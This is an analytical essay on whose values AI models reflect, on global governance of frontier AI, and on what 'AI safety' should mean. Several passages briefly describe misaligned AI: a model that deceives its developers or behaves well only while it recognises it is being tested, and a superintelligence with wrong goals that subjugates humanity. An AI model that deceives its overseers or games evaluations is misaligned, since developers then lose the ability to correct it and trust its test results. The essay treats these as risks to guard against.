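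Asking the questions in the local language helped even less. It changed the answers of all four models, but moved three of them slightly further from the views of people who speak that language. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 survey questions to four models in English and Chinese, and found that the answers depended more on the language than on the model.

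### What happens when researchers reword the questions

These scores are less precise than they look. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models the same questions but reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation of national averages. They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, which was based on making the model choose between people from two countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

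Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions, using 30 different introductions that varied the tone and the description of who was answering. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the variation within one model's answers to a question was larger than the typical difference between models. A change of tone alone moved one model 2.4 units across the cultural map, about as far as some countries are from each other. The models still leaned Western. With neutral wording, ten were in the self-expressive half of the map, and the other two refused too many questions to be placed. The evidence therefore supports the general claim that current models lean Western much better than it supports claims that a particular model resembles a particular country, such as Sweden or the Netherlands.

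Scenarios seem to give steadier results than direct questions about values. In *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two defensible courses of action. Their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers changed the model's role, the topic or other conditions, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) likewise found that rewording moved models' stated values moderately but hardly affected their decisions in scenarios.

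A model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to what it tells users. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 sets of results in which the correlation between models' questionnaire answers and their written responses to situations was 0.04, or almost none. The best evidence in the grieving user's case is therefore the work of Zhang and colleagues, who looked at the replies themselves.

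### What developers changed after asking the public

OpenAI has tried to take public opinion into account directly. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive requests. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

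The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted the document, so its answers may have matched people's partly because of that training. The figure is also an average, and agreement may have been much lower in some countries.

OpenAI's staff, with help from an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI accepted a change on political content meant for a broad audience, but not proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI says its reviewers had to consider dangers that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but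 it also shows how limited the public's role was. OpenAI consulted participants, but it chose the requests, drafted the amendments, decided which to accept, and never showed participants the final wording.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, runs a broader exercise from outside the companies. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds of online discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. CIP turns their views into tests for AI models. According to CIP's *Democracy and AI*, laboratories and governments adopt these tests to steer models, but developers are still not obliged to retrain a model that fails.

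A large survey doesn't by itself give the public influence either. IP Carrier's *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. Their answers could guide the company's products without settling how its models should respond to, for example, someone who is grieving.

### Three views of one reply

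A chatbot might reply kindly but in wholly secular terms to a devout Catholic in Brazil who is struggling with a loss. On one view, the system is misaligned because its developers fitted it to a minority's values and then offered it to everyone. The survey results give this view some support, but they also show that the minority doesn't correspond to a single country, so the same reply would suit a secular Brazilian and disappoint a devout Texan. If no model in PRISM was the favourite of most Americans, any single default is misaligned for many people, wherever its developers live.

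Matching the majority isn't always desirable either. Wightman and colleagues think that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain part of the gap between the models' answers and those of religious respondents, since most models either supported equal rights or declined to answer. If a gay man in a conservative country wrote about the death of his partner, a chatbot that reflected local opinion might well hurt him.

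People who put control first would say that the Brazilian's case is secondary, because whichever condolence a society prefers, its developers need a model that follows their instructions reliably and doesn't merely appear to do so during tests. They would add that a model that deceives its developers is dangerous whatever the society's values. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues partly support this view. Using ordinary collections of ratings, the researchers struggled to train models towards traditional values with any of four standard methods, but they did far better when the raters had seen a wider range of answers. A developer who had already decided to offer religious comfort would have needed that technical improvement to do so.

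Yet the same experiments show why control can't simply come first and the choice of values afterwards. The usual method of collecting ratings left out most religious replies, though no one had decided to exclude them. Kirk and colleagues therefore doubt that alignment divides neatly into a technical part and a part about values. The problem of control also differs somewhat between languages, since safeguards are weaker in some. The case for putting control first is strongest for models capable of catastrophe, because nearly everyone wants to prevent that and disputes about condolences are less urgent.

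People who see the choice of values as a question of political legitimacy care less about what a model says than about who decided it. A company might predict perfectly what Brazilians want and give it to them, but Brazilians would still have no way to change the policy if the company later changed its mind. OpenAI names legitimacy as one aim of its public exercise, though it kept the final decision for itself. It is hard to find a better authority. Chinese content rules come from a government, but users in Brazil had no say in them. A worldwide vote would let the largest countries decide for the smallest, and PRISM's simulations suggest that a choice that raises average satisfaction can still leave a minority worse off.

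A chatbot can adapt to the mourner's values by asking whether faith is a comfort, or by using cues such as a mention of a funeral mass, and the answer affects only the mourner. Adapting would not work if the dead man's brother asked how to stop the widow from inheriting the house. Customs and laws on inheritance differ between societies, and a chatbot that adapted to the brother's values would favor him over the widow, who isn't in the conversation. Better control would make the chatbot follow its rule on such requests more reliably, but somebody would still have to decide the rule, and the widow has as much at stake in that decision as the brother.

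## Would rules made by a few countries hold worldwide?

Governments, like chatbot developers, make rules for people who had no part in writing them. Oladimeji complains that Africa is largely absent while others set the norms for AI. This is a matter of fairness, and also of safety if the absence makes the rules less effective. Excluded countries might ignore the rules, for example, or the countries writing them might miss dangers that the excluded ones would have pointed out. How much one country's absence matters depends on the danger, because some protections fail if a single country stays out, while a handful of countries can secure other protections for everybody.

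### Smallpox and the polio vaccine

The economist Scott Barrett develops this distinction in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He writes about goods that benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide them. There is no world government to tax countries for such goods, so they depend on voluntary effort. Some require every country to contribute, while others require only one.

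Barrett calls eradicating a disease a "weakest link" good, because the result depends on the country that does least. If smallpox had survived anywhere, it could have spread again, and every other country would have had to keep vaccinating. The knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine is a "best shot" good, which one successful country can provide for all. An American charity paid for the research behind both main polio vaccines, which health workers now use all over the world. Other goods, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depend on the total effort, so the absence of a small country hardly matters.

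In 1967 smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Wiping it out took about ten years and $98 million in international assistance, and was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. At a discount rate of 3%, which makes later savings count for less, a permanent saving of that size is worth $45 billion ($1.35 billion ÷ 0.03), or 459 times what the donors spent.

Even so, the campaign nearly failed. Some poor countries could not eliminate smallpox by themselves, and richer countries' voluntary contributions were small. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that success was not inevitable, although in theory every country had reason enough to do its part. A vote at the World Health Organization would not have been enough, because when a goal depends on the weakest link, the weakest country must be able as well as willing to do its part.

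An invented example illustrates how much ability matters. Suppose that a dangerous AI tool could leak onto the internet from any of 20 countries, and that each has an independent 5% chance of failing to prevent this. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Training and equipment that cut each country's chance of failure to 1% would raise the chance that all succeed to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If only two countries could make the tool, the chance that both succeed would be about 90% even without the training and equipment.

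### Which AI dangers depend on every country

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that very few countries could host it. An agreement to limit training would need all of those countries, because a single refusal might be enough to defeat the limit. It would not need other countries, such as Barbados, whose decision to sign or refuse would not change the number of dangerous models.

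Safety research, like the polio vaccine, can be used far from where it was developed. If a laboratory in London publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, developers in Hangzhou can use it. A country without any laboratories also benefits, as long as the developers adopt the method.

Models and tools that anyone can download are closer to smallpox. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post by Sumaya Nur Adan for the research centre GovAI, gives the example of AI tools for biological design. If one country fails to stop somebody from publishing a tool that helps build biological weapons, people everywhere can get it. Many countries may already be able to produce such tools, because the tools need comparatively little computing power.

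Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same category, and expects governments to spend too little on prevention. Each government gets only a fraction of the benefit of prevention and cannot rely on the others, so it stockpiles vaccines instead. Governments worried about a harmful downloadable model have a similar choice. They can protect their own hospitals and power stations from AI-assisted attacks without waiting for a treaty, and probably should if they doubt that a treaty would hold.

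Surveillance mostly harms people who live under the government that uses it. Foreign governments can forbid their companies to export surveillance software, but a supplier elsewhere may sell it instead. Those governments also cannot provide the courts and regulators that Orembo thinks African safety depends on. Sending more African delegates to a global forum would therefore do little about surveillance in Africa unless those delegates got the law changed at home.

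A developer could also move to escape the rules. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution, where one group of countries makes its factories cleaner and production shifts to countries that haven't done so. A strict testing law in California might likewise drive a developer to a place with cheap electricity and no such law.

| Danger | Whose cooperation a rule needs | What happens if one country stays out |
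|---|---|---|
| Training of a dangerous frontier model | Every country able to host the training | Little, unless it is one of those countries |
| Publication of a tool useful for weapons | Every country where someone could build it | People everywhere may get the tool |
| Surveillance by a government | Mainly the government concerned | Its own residents bear most of the harm |
| Developers who move to avoid rules | Countries with enough chips and electricity | Developers have somewhere to go |

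The number of countries needed to enforce a rule will probably grow. Adan points out that as training becomes cheaper and technical knowledge spreads, many more countries will gain the abilities that a few have today. A rule that two governments can enforce this year might require twenty in a few years.

### Why bring more governments in

Adan wrote the post shortly before the Bletchley summit, mainly for officials in rich countries who preferred to talk among themselves. Besides the spread of AI, it gives four reasons to include the Global South early. Countries that help write an agreement are more likely to keep to it. Those left out may join a rival group. Experts in the Global South know about problems that are less common in rich countries, and some of its countries have unusual experience of the AI industry because their workers gather and label its data. Finally, excluding most of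 the world from decisions that affect it is wrong.

The evidence for the first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Adan cites two failed agreements led by large economies, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and suggests that they faltered because exclusion bred mistrust. But they also failed in large part because of opposition within rich countries. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

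The warning about rival groups has been more accurate. Adan expected China to court countries that the West neglected, and it has since done so through WAICO. But Brazil, which attended the Bletchley summit, joined WAICO too, so inviting a country to a Western summit doesn't guarantee that it will stay out of rival groups.

The United States has also been gathering partners through Pax Silica, its group for securing supplies of chips and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI at the group's June 2026 summit. If the United States and China compete for members by offering chips and light regulation, safety rules could weaken whichever country wins.

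Rules written in rich countries may not work elsewhere, which is another argument for inclusion. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes how Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair. More than 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt roads, but the existing software had been trained on smooth American and European ones. The government and a team of scientists had to label pictures of Tanzanian roads and train a new system. A rule that based approval on foreign test results would have allowed the existing software to be used in Tanzania.

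Anthony and colleagues also think that people trust AI less when others set its priorities. They cite a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. The poll doesn't show that exclusion caused the distrust, which could have come from experience with other technologies or with people's own governments. For safety, it matters more whether officials would enforce a rule they had no part in making. They would plausibly enforce it half-heartedly, but nobody has observed this because no binding worldwide rule for frontier AI exists yet.

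Some excluded governments control materials that the AI industry needs. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa brought up their minerals when they spoke about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but much of it goes into batteries for cars and phones. An embargo would therefore hurt other industries at least as much as AI, and Congo would lose the income. South Africa linked its minerals to processing and technological development in Africa. These countries may find it easier to use their minerals to attract factories than to gain a say in how OpenAI tests its models.

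### Why a small group might do better

The simplest argument for a small group is that few countries have the computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a dataset of 500 machines, with about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. An agreement between those two countries would cover about 90% of that performance.

The figures are from the first half of 2025 and are incomplete. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that its database covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and warns that the national shares could change dramatically. Epoch AI has since stopped maintaining the database. A newer chart in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (2026) uses a different Epoch AI database, which lists notable models instead of machines. By that measure, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier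 models.

Two countries can also enforce an agreement more easily than many can. Barrett's example is the Great Lakes, which Canada and the United States share. Each would stop polluting if the other did. If Canada cheated, the United States would have good reason to pollute again, because its restraint was worthwhile only while both kept to the deal. With fifty countries around the lake, the other 49 would mostly harm themselves if they all resumed polluting to punish one cheat, so the cheat could expect them not to. By the same logic, the United States and China could enforce a limit on AI training more credibly than the whole UN could, provided that each could check on the other, which would be hard because a training run is easier to hide than pollution in a lake.

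Adan accepts that small groups reach agreement faster and that their rules sometimes spread. The EU's data protection law influenced legislation around the world, and a plan for a minimum corporate tax rate grew from talks in the OECD and G20 to include more than 130 countries. Safety rules for models can spread even without new laws in other countries. If American law made a developer fix a model before release, users in Nairobi would get the fixed version too.

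Research on treaties gives another reason to start small. Suppose eleven countries disagree about how strict a rule should be. If all of them join and decide by majority, they will choose the rule that the sixth-strictest country wants. If the five strictest start without the rest, they will choose the rule that the third-strictest wants, which is tougher. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that a group that starts this way and admits others gradually can largely avoid the usual trade-off between the number of members and how much each has to do. Its data come from the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

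World trade offers some support for the trade-off. Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that the World Trade Organization and its predecessor became less effective at promoting trade between members as membership grew.

But *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) showed that the result for the eleven countries depends on all of them adopting the same policy. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did not require every member to cut its pollution to the same level. In Gilligan's model, each country can accept a different limit, so admitting a reluctant country doesn't make the others do less. Parts of an AI agreement could work like this, with richer members paying for more testing or reporting more incidents. A ban on publishing weapon-making tools could not, because tools published in one exempt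 country would be available everywhere. The trade-off is therefore most troublesome for the dangers that take the most countries to prevent.

The design of a treaty also affects who joins. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues compared more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. More countries joined treaties that offered financial or technical help, or that had a procedure for settling disputes. The comparison covers only treaties that governments concluded, so it may make cooperation look easier than it is. Still, it suggests that inspections in an AI treaty would deter fewer governments than one might expect, and that financial help would lead more of them to join.

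The hardest problem for advocates of a small group is choosing its members. Downs and colleagues propose a core of countries that want strict rules. In AI, a limit on training needs the countries with the computers, and these are not necessarily the keenest on limits. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that the American president, Donald Trump, has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax". A group made up only of countries that want strict rules could agree on an excellent one that applied to hardly any frontier models, but a group that included the countries with the computers might not agree on any rule.

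### What African governments would bring

Adding governments to a negotiation changes its agenda. The best indication of what ten of those governments would ask for comes from Iluobe and Selvan, whose study of African documents found great enthusiasm for development and little about loss of control or concentrated power. The speeches and statements were too few and too varied for software to sort reliably, so Iluobe and Selvan read them in full and grouped the governments by how their leaders and ministers talked.

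Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia presented AI mainly as a source of growth. Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda were equally ambitious but said more about governance. Kenya, Morocco, South Africa and the African Union put the most weight on ethics and regulation. Morocco stressed the dangers of advanced AI most, and was the only country whose statements did not make development the top priority.

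For the strategies, Iluobe and Selvan also graded each document's tone and whether it named institutions and ways to enforce its promises. A country's strategy and speeches did not always match. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly high on safety, but its speeches scored low.

Iluobe and Selvan attribute the silence about frontier dangers partly to other harms being easier to govern. Disinformation and privacy breaches have identifiable victims, and existing agencies can handle both. Politicians also notice deepfakes because deepfakes often target them. Loss of control has no victims yet, and no ministry is obviously responsible for it. Iluobe and Selvan also reject the idea that safety is a luxury for developed countries, because disinformation and job losses are already problems in Africa and dependence on foreign systems gets harder to undo with time.

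The study is a limited guide to how these governments would negotiate. Governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can carry out, and what officials say in speeches depends on the occasion and the audience. The countries in the study are also among the most engaged with AI in Africa, where most states have no AI strategy. And a government that has never discussed loss of control might still support a strict rule against it if the rule cost nothing and came with help for its regulators.

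More importantly, the study has no comparison group. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that Africa is not alone in putting adoption before governance. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American speaker at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026 emphasised adoption and economic growth. Several of the African strategies have a similar emphasis. Unless someone grades American, French and Japanese documents in the same way, it is impossible to say whether including African members would raise or lower the average concern about catastrophic risk among the governments making the rules.

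Government delegations may also be more enthusiastic about AI than the people they represent. The African documents are full of optimism, while the 2021 poll found the most distrust in lower-income countries. This contrast is only suggestive, because the poll predates ChatGPT and covers many countries outside Africa.

### Geneva and New York

Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of participant to give top priority to capacity-building, which means training officials and acquiring computers and expertise. Most other groups put safety first. This may suggest that involving more governments would push safety down the agenda, but the ranking covers governments in general, not just those of the Global South, and the two priorities overlap for some dangers. In the invented example of the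 leaking tool, capacity-building raised the chance of success from 36% to 82%.

Whether the money improves safety depends on what it buys. A laboratory that can test models, or a team that responds to cyberattacks, makes a country less of a weak point in global safety. A data centre for local companies may do more for growth than for safety, and could make the country another possible source of dangerous models. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for financing, measurable progress and capacity-building, mainly so that AI can serve development.

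Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that had raised AI at the General Assembly in September, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News. Countries in the Global South did not share a single position in the speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected.

Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, since AI will affect all of them. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. India stressed each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them, which is hard to reconcile with strict common limits. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and promised to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents, to offer them tax incentives and not to regulate in advance. If Milei keeps his promises and a developer moves there to avoid testing, Argentina could become the lax jurisdiction that other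 countries worry about.

Nigeria's vice-president, speaking for the president, said "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", but that line is a poor guide to how Nigerian officials would vote on a testing rule. In the same speech, he acknowledged that AI could help to wage war. Nigeria's AI strategy, which Iluobe and Selvan rated highly on safety, also includes a formal framework for assessing risks.

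Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A pause would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few American and Chinese companies. People who think those models could kill millions may consider this a minor drawback, but a country without such models has reason to ask what it would get in return for accepting a pause.

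The most concrete proposal came from Finland and Norway, which launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes certain levels of ability. It also says countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

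Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Seven of the countries are outside the West: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa are two of the three countries that Iluobe and Selvan found most interested in regulation. So a broad group can endorse strong language about frontier models, and including poorer countries doesn't always turn a safety text into one about development.

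The call is not binding, though, and does not say which abilities would trigger a meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By the count of AI supercomputers, all other countries combined, whether or not they signed, had only about a tenth of the computing power.

Even the two sponsors differed over how large the forum should be. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's interviews, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN.

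Researchers and campaigners outside the West have asked for different things from their governments. Writing from Asia, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, want the UN to set up a permanent group on catastrophic risks, with members from every region and the power to commission technical assessments. They also make the weakest-link argument for capacity-building: if a regulator in Southeast Asia can't evaluate a frontier model, everyone else may find out about the model's faults too late.

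The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) focuses more on corporate power. It demands publicly owned computing facilities and an end to the extraction of labour, minerals and water from poorer countries. If only ministries could take part, negotiators would hear little of either case. A government could include independent experts in its delegation, but it would still decide what they could say.

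### When more members would make the rules safer

More members would strengthen a rule against publishing dangerous tools if the new members could enforce it. They would add little to a limit on frontier training until more countries could train frontier models, and they might weaken it if each could block a decision. The United States and China could negotiate that limit by themselves and promise to admit other countries as they became able to train such models. In the meantime, the other countries could refuse to buy untested models. If twenty governments did so together, developers would have a financial reason to test their models.

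The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for bringing in countries that have less to gain. Richer countries stood to benefit most from saving the ozone layer, and poorer ones had other priorities. In 1990 the members agreed to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett thinks the payments and the trade restrictions together made joining better than staying out.

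An AI agreement could copy both parts by giving members trained evaluators, computing time and access to strong models, and denying advanced chips to countries that refused to join. This would partly answer Pakistan, since members would get a share in existing AI along with slower progress at the frontier.

If members received copies of the models to run as they liked, the agreement would spread the abilities it was meant to contain and increase the number of countries from which something could leak. If they used the models through the developer's own servers, the developer could still watch for misuse. But its government could also cut off a whole country during an unrelated dispute, and Pakistan would have good reason to call that gatekeeping.

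## Should unequal representation be called a safety problem?

Critics who call a pause on frontier AI "gatekeeping" may mean that it would be unfair to countries without strong models, or that those countries would have little reason to help enforce it, which would make everyone less safe. Much of the writing on representation uses "safety" for both complaints. The label matters because donors and governments give money and attention to work called safety.

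### Three views

Safety might mean freedom from serious harm for everyone whom AI affects. Under this definition, a field that ignores harms to some people is failing at safety even before those harms occur, just as a bridge inspector who skips every bridge in one district is failing at the job even if none of them has collapsed.

On the instrumental view, unequal representation is a safety problem if and only if it increases the expected harm from AI, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size. Adding Kenyan testers to a team, for example, makes AI safer if it lowers this total and less safe if it raises it. If the total stays the same, their absence was not a safety problem.

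According to the justice view, people have a right to take part in decisions that put them at risk, whether or not their participation would improve those decisions. Democracies treat voting this way, since citizens don't have to prove that they will choose well.

Few writers keep to one view. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in 2023. Its central claim is instrumental, though its title suggests the justice view. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises the article as a case against a narrow technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the society around it. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes the article's claim that "Only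 a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI".

The word "only" makes the claim too strong, because a developer can limit one danger by removing recipes for nerve gas from a model's training data, without studying any institutions. The claim is more convincing for software that stops welfare payments, where the damage depends on whether people can appeal. Even there, a sociotechnical approach doesn't have to involve anyone new, because a team in London could study Kenya's courts.

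*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* also mixes the views. It defines the field to include ethical, economic and environmental harms as well as existential ones, which fits the definitional view. But it argues for including Africans in the debate mainly on instrumental grounds, because governance measures may otherwise fail to address the dangers Africa faces. In the introduction to the Brookings series, Okolo objects to exclusion on grounds of both power and robustness, and adds that AI also disproportionately harms Black, Indigenous, disabled and poor people in rich Western countries. If so, a panel of well-paid professionals from forty countries could still leave out many of the people most at risk.

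### From counting a harm to giving people a say

A wide definition of safety is a more direct argument for coverage than for representation, because it requires somebody to study harms to Nigerians but doesn't require the researchers to be Nigerian. The argument for representation also needs the claim that outsiders can't tell what counts as a harm.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) comes close to calling unequal representation a safety problem in itself. It argues that every technology is political and that only continuing participation by citizens can make it safe for everyone it affects. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report a similar argument by Marie-Therese Png of Oxford, who told a meeting at Stanford that power determines what people recognise as a risk. This is persuasive about harms to dignity or a way of life, which outsiders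 easily misjudge, but less so about a translation that tells a patient to take insecticide, which outsiders can also recognise as dangerous.

At the same meeting, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT offered a mathematical argument for inclusion, based on a result he proved with Simon Zhuang about machines that pursue an incomplete goal. In an invented example, a recommender system divides 100 units of attention between news for farmers, x, and news for traders, y. Each group starts with 50 units, the split that maximises the total value to both groups, ln x + ln y. But the developer asked only the farmers what they wanted, so the system maximises ln x and keeps taking units from the traders while any remain. As y approaches zero, ln y falls without limit, so the traders end up much worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the system's benefits.

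Safety researchers will find this argument hard to dismiss, because they use the same reasoning to explain why a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous. But some of them doubted that it applies to real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If farmers and traders both want accurate weather forecasts, a system that serves one group will partly serve the other. The argument also shows only that the developer must know what traders want, and a good survey might be enough for that, without a trader on the committee.

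The justice view covers claims that a survey can't satisfy. In 2023, Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, described residents of Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, who were fighting a planned Google data centre. They expected it to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. An engineer could treat the water use as a harm and design a cooling system that needs less, but the residents might still object that nobody had asked them whether they wanted a data centre at all.

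Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a wide definition of safety but leave questions of power and legitimacy outside it. They also point out that explaining an automated decision to people and letting them challenge it may do them justice without preventing any future harm. In a November 2023 speech, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023) of Data & Society was wary of the safety label even in this wide sense, and observed that the speech still anchored policy to "safe AI". A data centre in Cerrillos could be perfectly safe and still lack the residents' consent.

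### The case for a narrow meaning

Some researchers want to reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes, or only for loss of control over AI. They can still consider other harms important. Their position mainly limits which harms count toward the instrumental total, so it doesn't compete with all three views. They can also support fair representation elsewhere as a matter of justice.

Their case begins with the size and permanence of the loss. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) summarises the reasoning that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could kill or subjugate humanity, and that people would have to prevent this in advance because they could not beat such a system afterwards. Nobody could correct or compensate for an extinction, whereas a bank with an unfair scoring rule can change the rule and compensate the people it refused.

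The technical problem also differs, because a very capable model might recognise a test and behave well only until the test ended, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog is not hiding an ability to do so. Researchers studying such models therefore need methods that work against a system trying to defeat them. A reviewer who judged those methods by how much they improve today's cars would reject useful research.

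Urgency matters as well. A contributor to the forum thread *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* writes that "A fire department isn't a government", and should put out the fire before asking for everyone's views. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI has a 0.1% chance each year of killing everybody, and that a new rule would remove the danger. Three months of worldwide consultation before adopting the rule would add a 0.025% chance of extinction, or two million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

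With the same numbers, consultation can be the safer choice if the rule might not work. Suppose the rule has an 80% chance of working if governments adopt it at once, and a 90% chance if they hear from everyone first. Over ten years, the chance of extinction would be about 0.2% without consultation and 0.12% with it. The comparison with a fire is therefore strongest when the firefighters already know how to put the fire out, but methods for controlling advanced AI are still unreliable.

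The last part of the case is that a field will have trouble explaining its subject to government ministers if it has to keep renaming it. *Alignment and safety part one*, a post by a founding research director of the British institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. The writer sees this as an effort to gain legitimacy by including problems such as car crashes. The term then became so broad that others promoted "AI existential safety" to name the original concern.

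Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that under a wide definition, catastrophes no longer come first automatically, but preventing one would still get priority if that would reduce harm the most. They suspect that it would not. They also think a narrow definition separates related work. For example, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both appear in their training text.

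This is a good answer in theory, but it assumes that donors and governments rank projects by merit. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives a reason to doubt that. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when a law isn't working, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht makes this comparison about popular campaigns, but it also applies to definitions of safety. If the field is defined broadly, work on harms with visible victims may win funding even when those harms are not the largest. The best argument for a narrow definition depends on institutions having this weakness, and it would fail for an institution that could protect a budget for invisible risks.

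### Four cases

The views give different answers when safety and fairness come apart.

| Case | Definitional view | Instrumental view | Justice view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring shuts out informal workers | A safety failure if the loss is serious | A safety problem if including workers would reduce the loss | Unfair if workers have no say or appeal |
| A safeguard is weaker in one language | A safety failure if speakers face serious harm | A safety problem wherever it raises the risk | Unfair to speakers who had no say |
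| A panel with no African member is correct | No failure if it covers Africans' harms | No problem unless people ignore its findings | Unfair if it decides for Africans |
| A diverse panel misses a catastrophic risk | A failure towards everyone | A failure if a better choice of members would have lowered the risk | No unfairness in who took part |

The credit case is difficult for the definitional view because measuring the harm requires a standard of comparison. Suppose 100 informal traders would all repay a loan. Human loan officers used to accept 30 of them, and the new software accepts none. The software has harmed 30 people compared with the officers, but it has failed all 100 compared with a fair lender. Counting all 100 would make AI safety responsible for discrimination that existed before AI, while using the lower figure would treat the officers' prejudice as an acceptable baseline.

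People who hold the instrumental view have to specify where representation would help. A traders' representative at the central bank might help the traders a great deal, while another African on a body that tests frontier models might not help them at all, because such bodies don't test lenders. People who prefer the narrow meaning would leave the whole case to banking regulators, which is reasonable in countries where those regulators can act.

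People who hold any of the three views can condemn the weaker safeguard, and so can people who care only about catastrophes, because someone trying to make a weapon can choose which language to use. The justice view is the least informative here because it concerns only the people who speak the language. On the instrumental view, the right remedy is whatever fixes the safeguard, which may be hiring translators rather than giving a Kenyan authority over the tests. People who hold the definitional view must distinguish inequality from harm. If a model gave dangerous answers to one request in a million in English and two in a million in Swahili, Swahili speakers would have less protection than English speakers, but perhaps enough.

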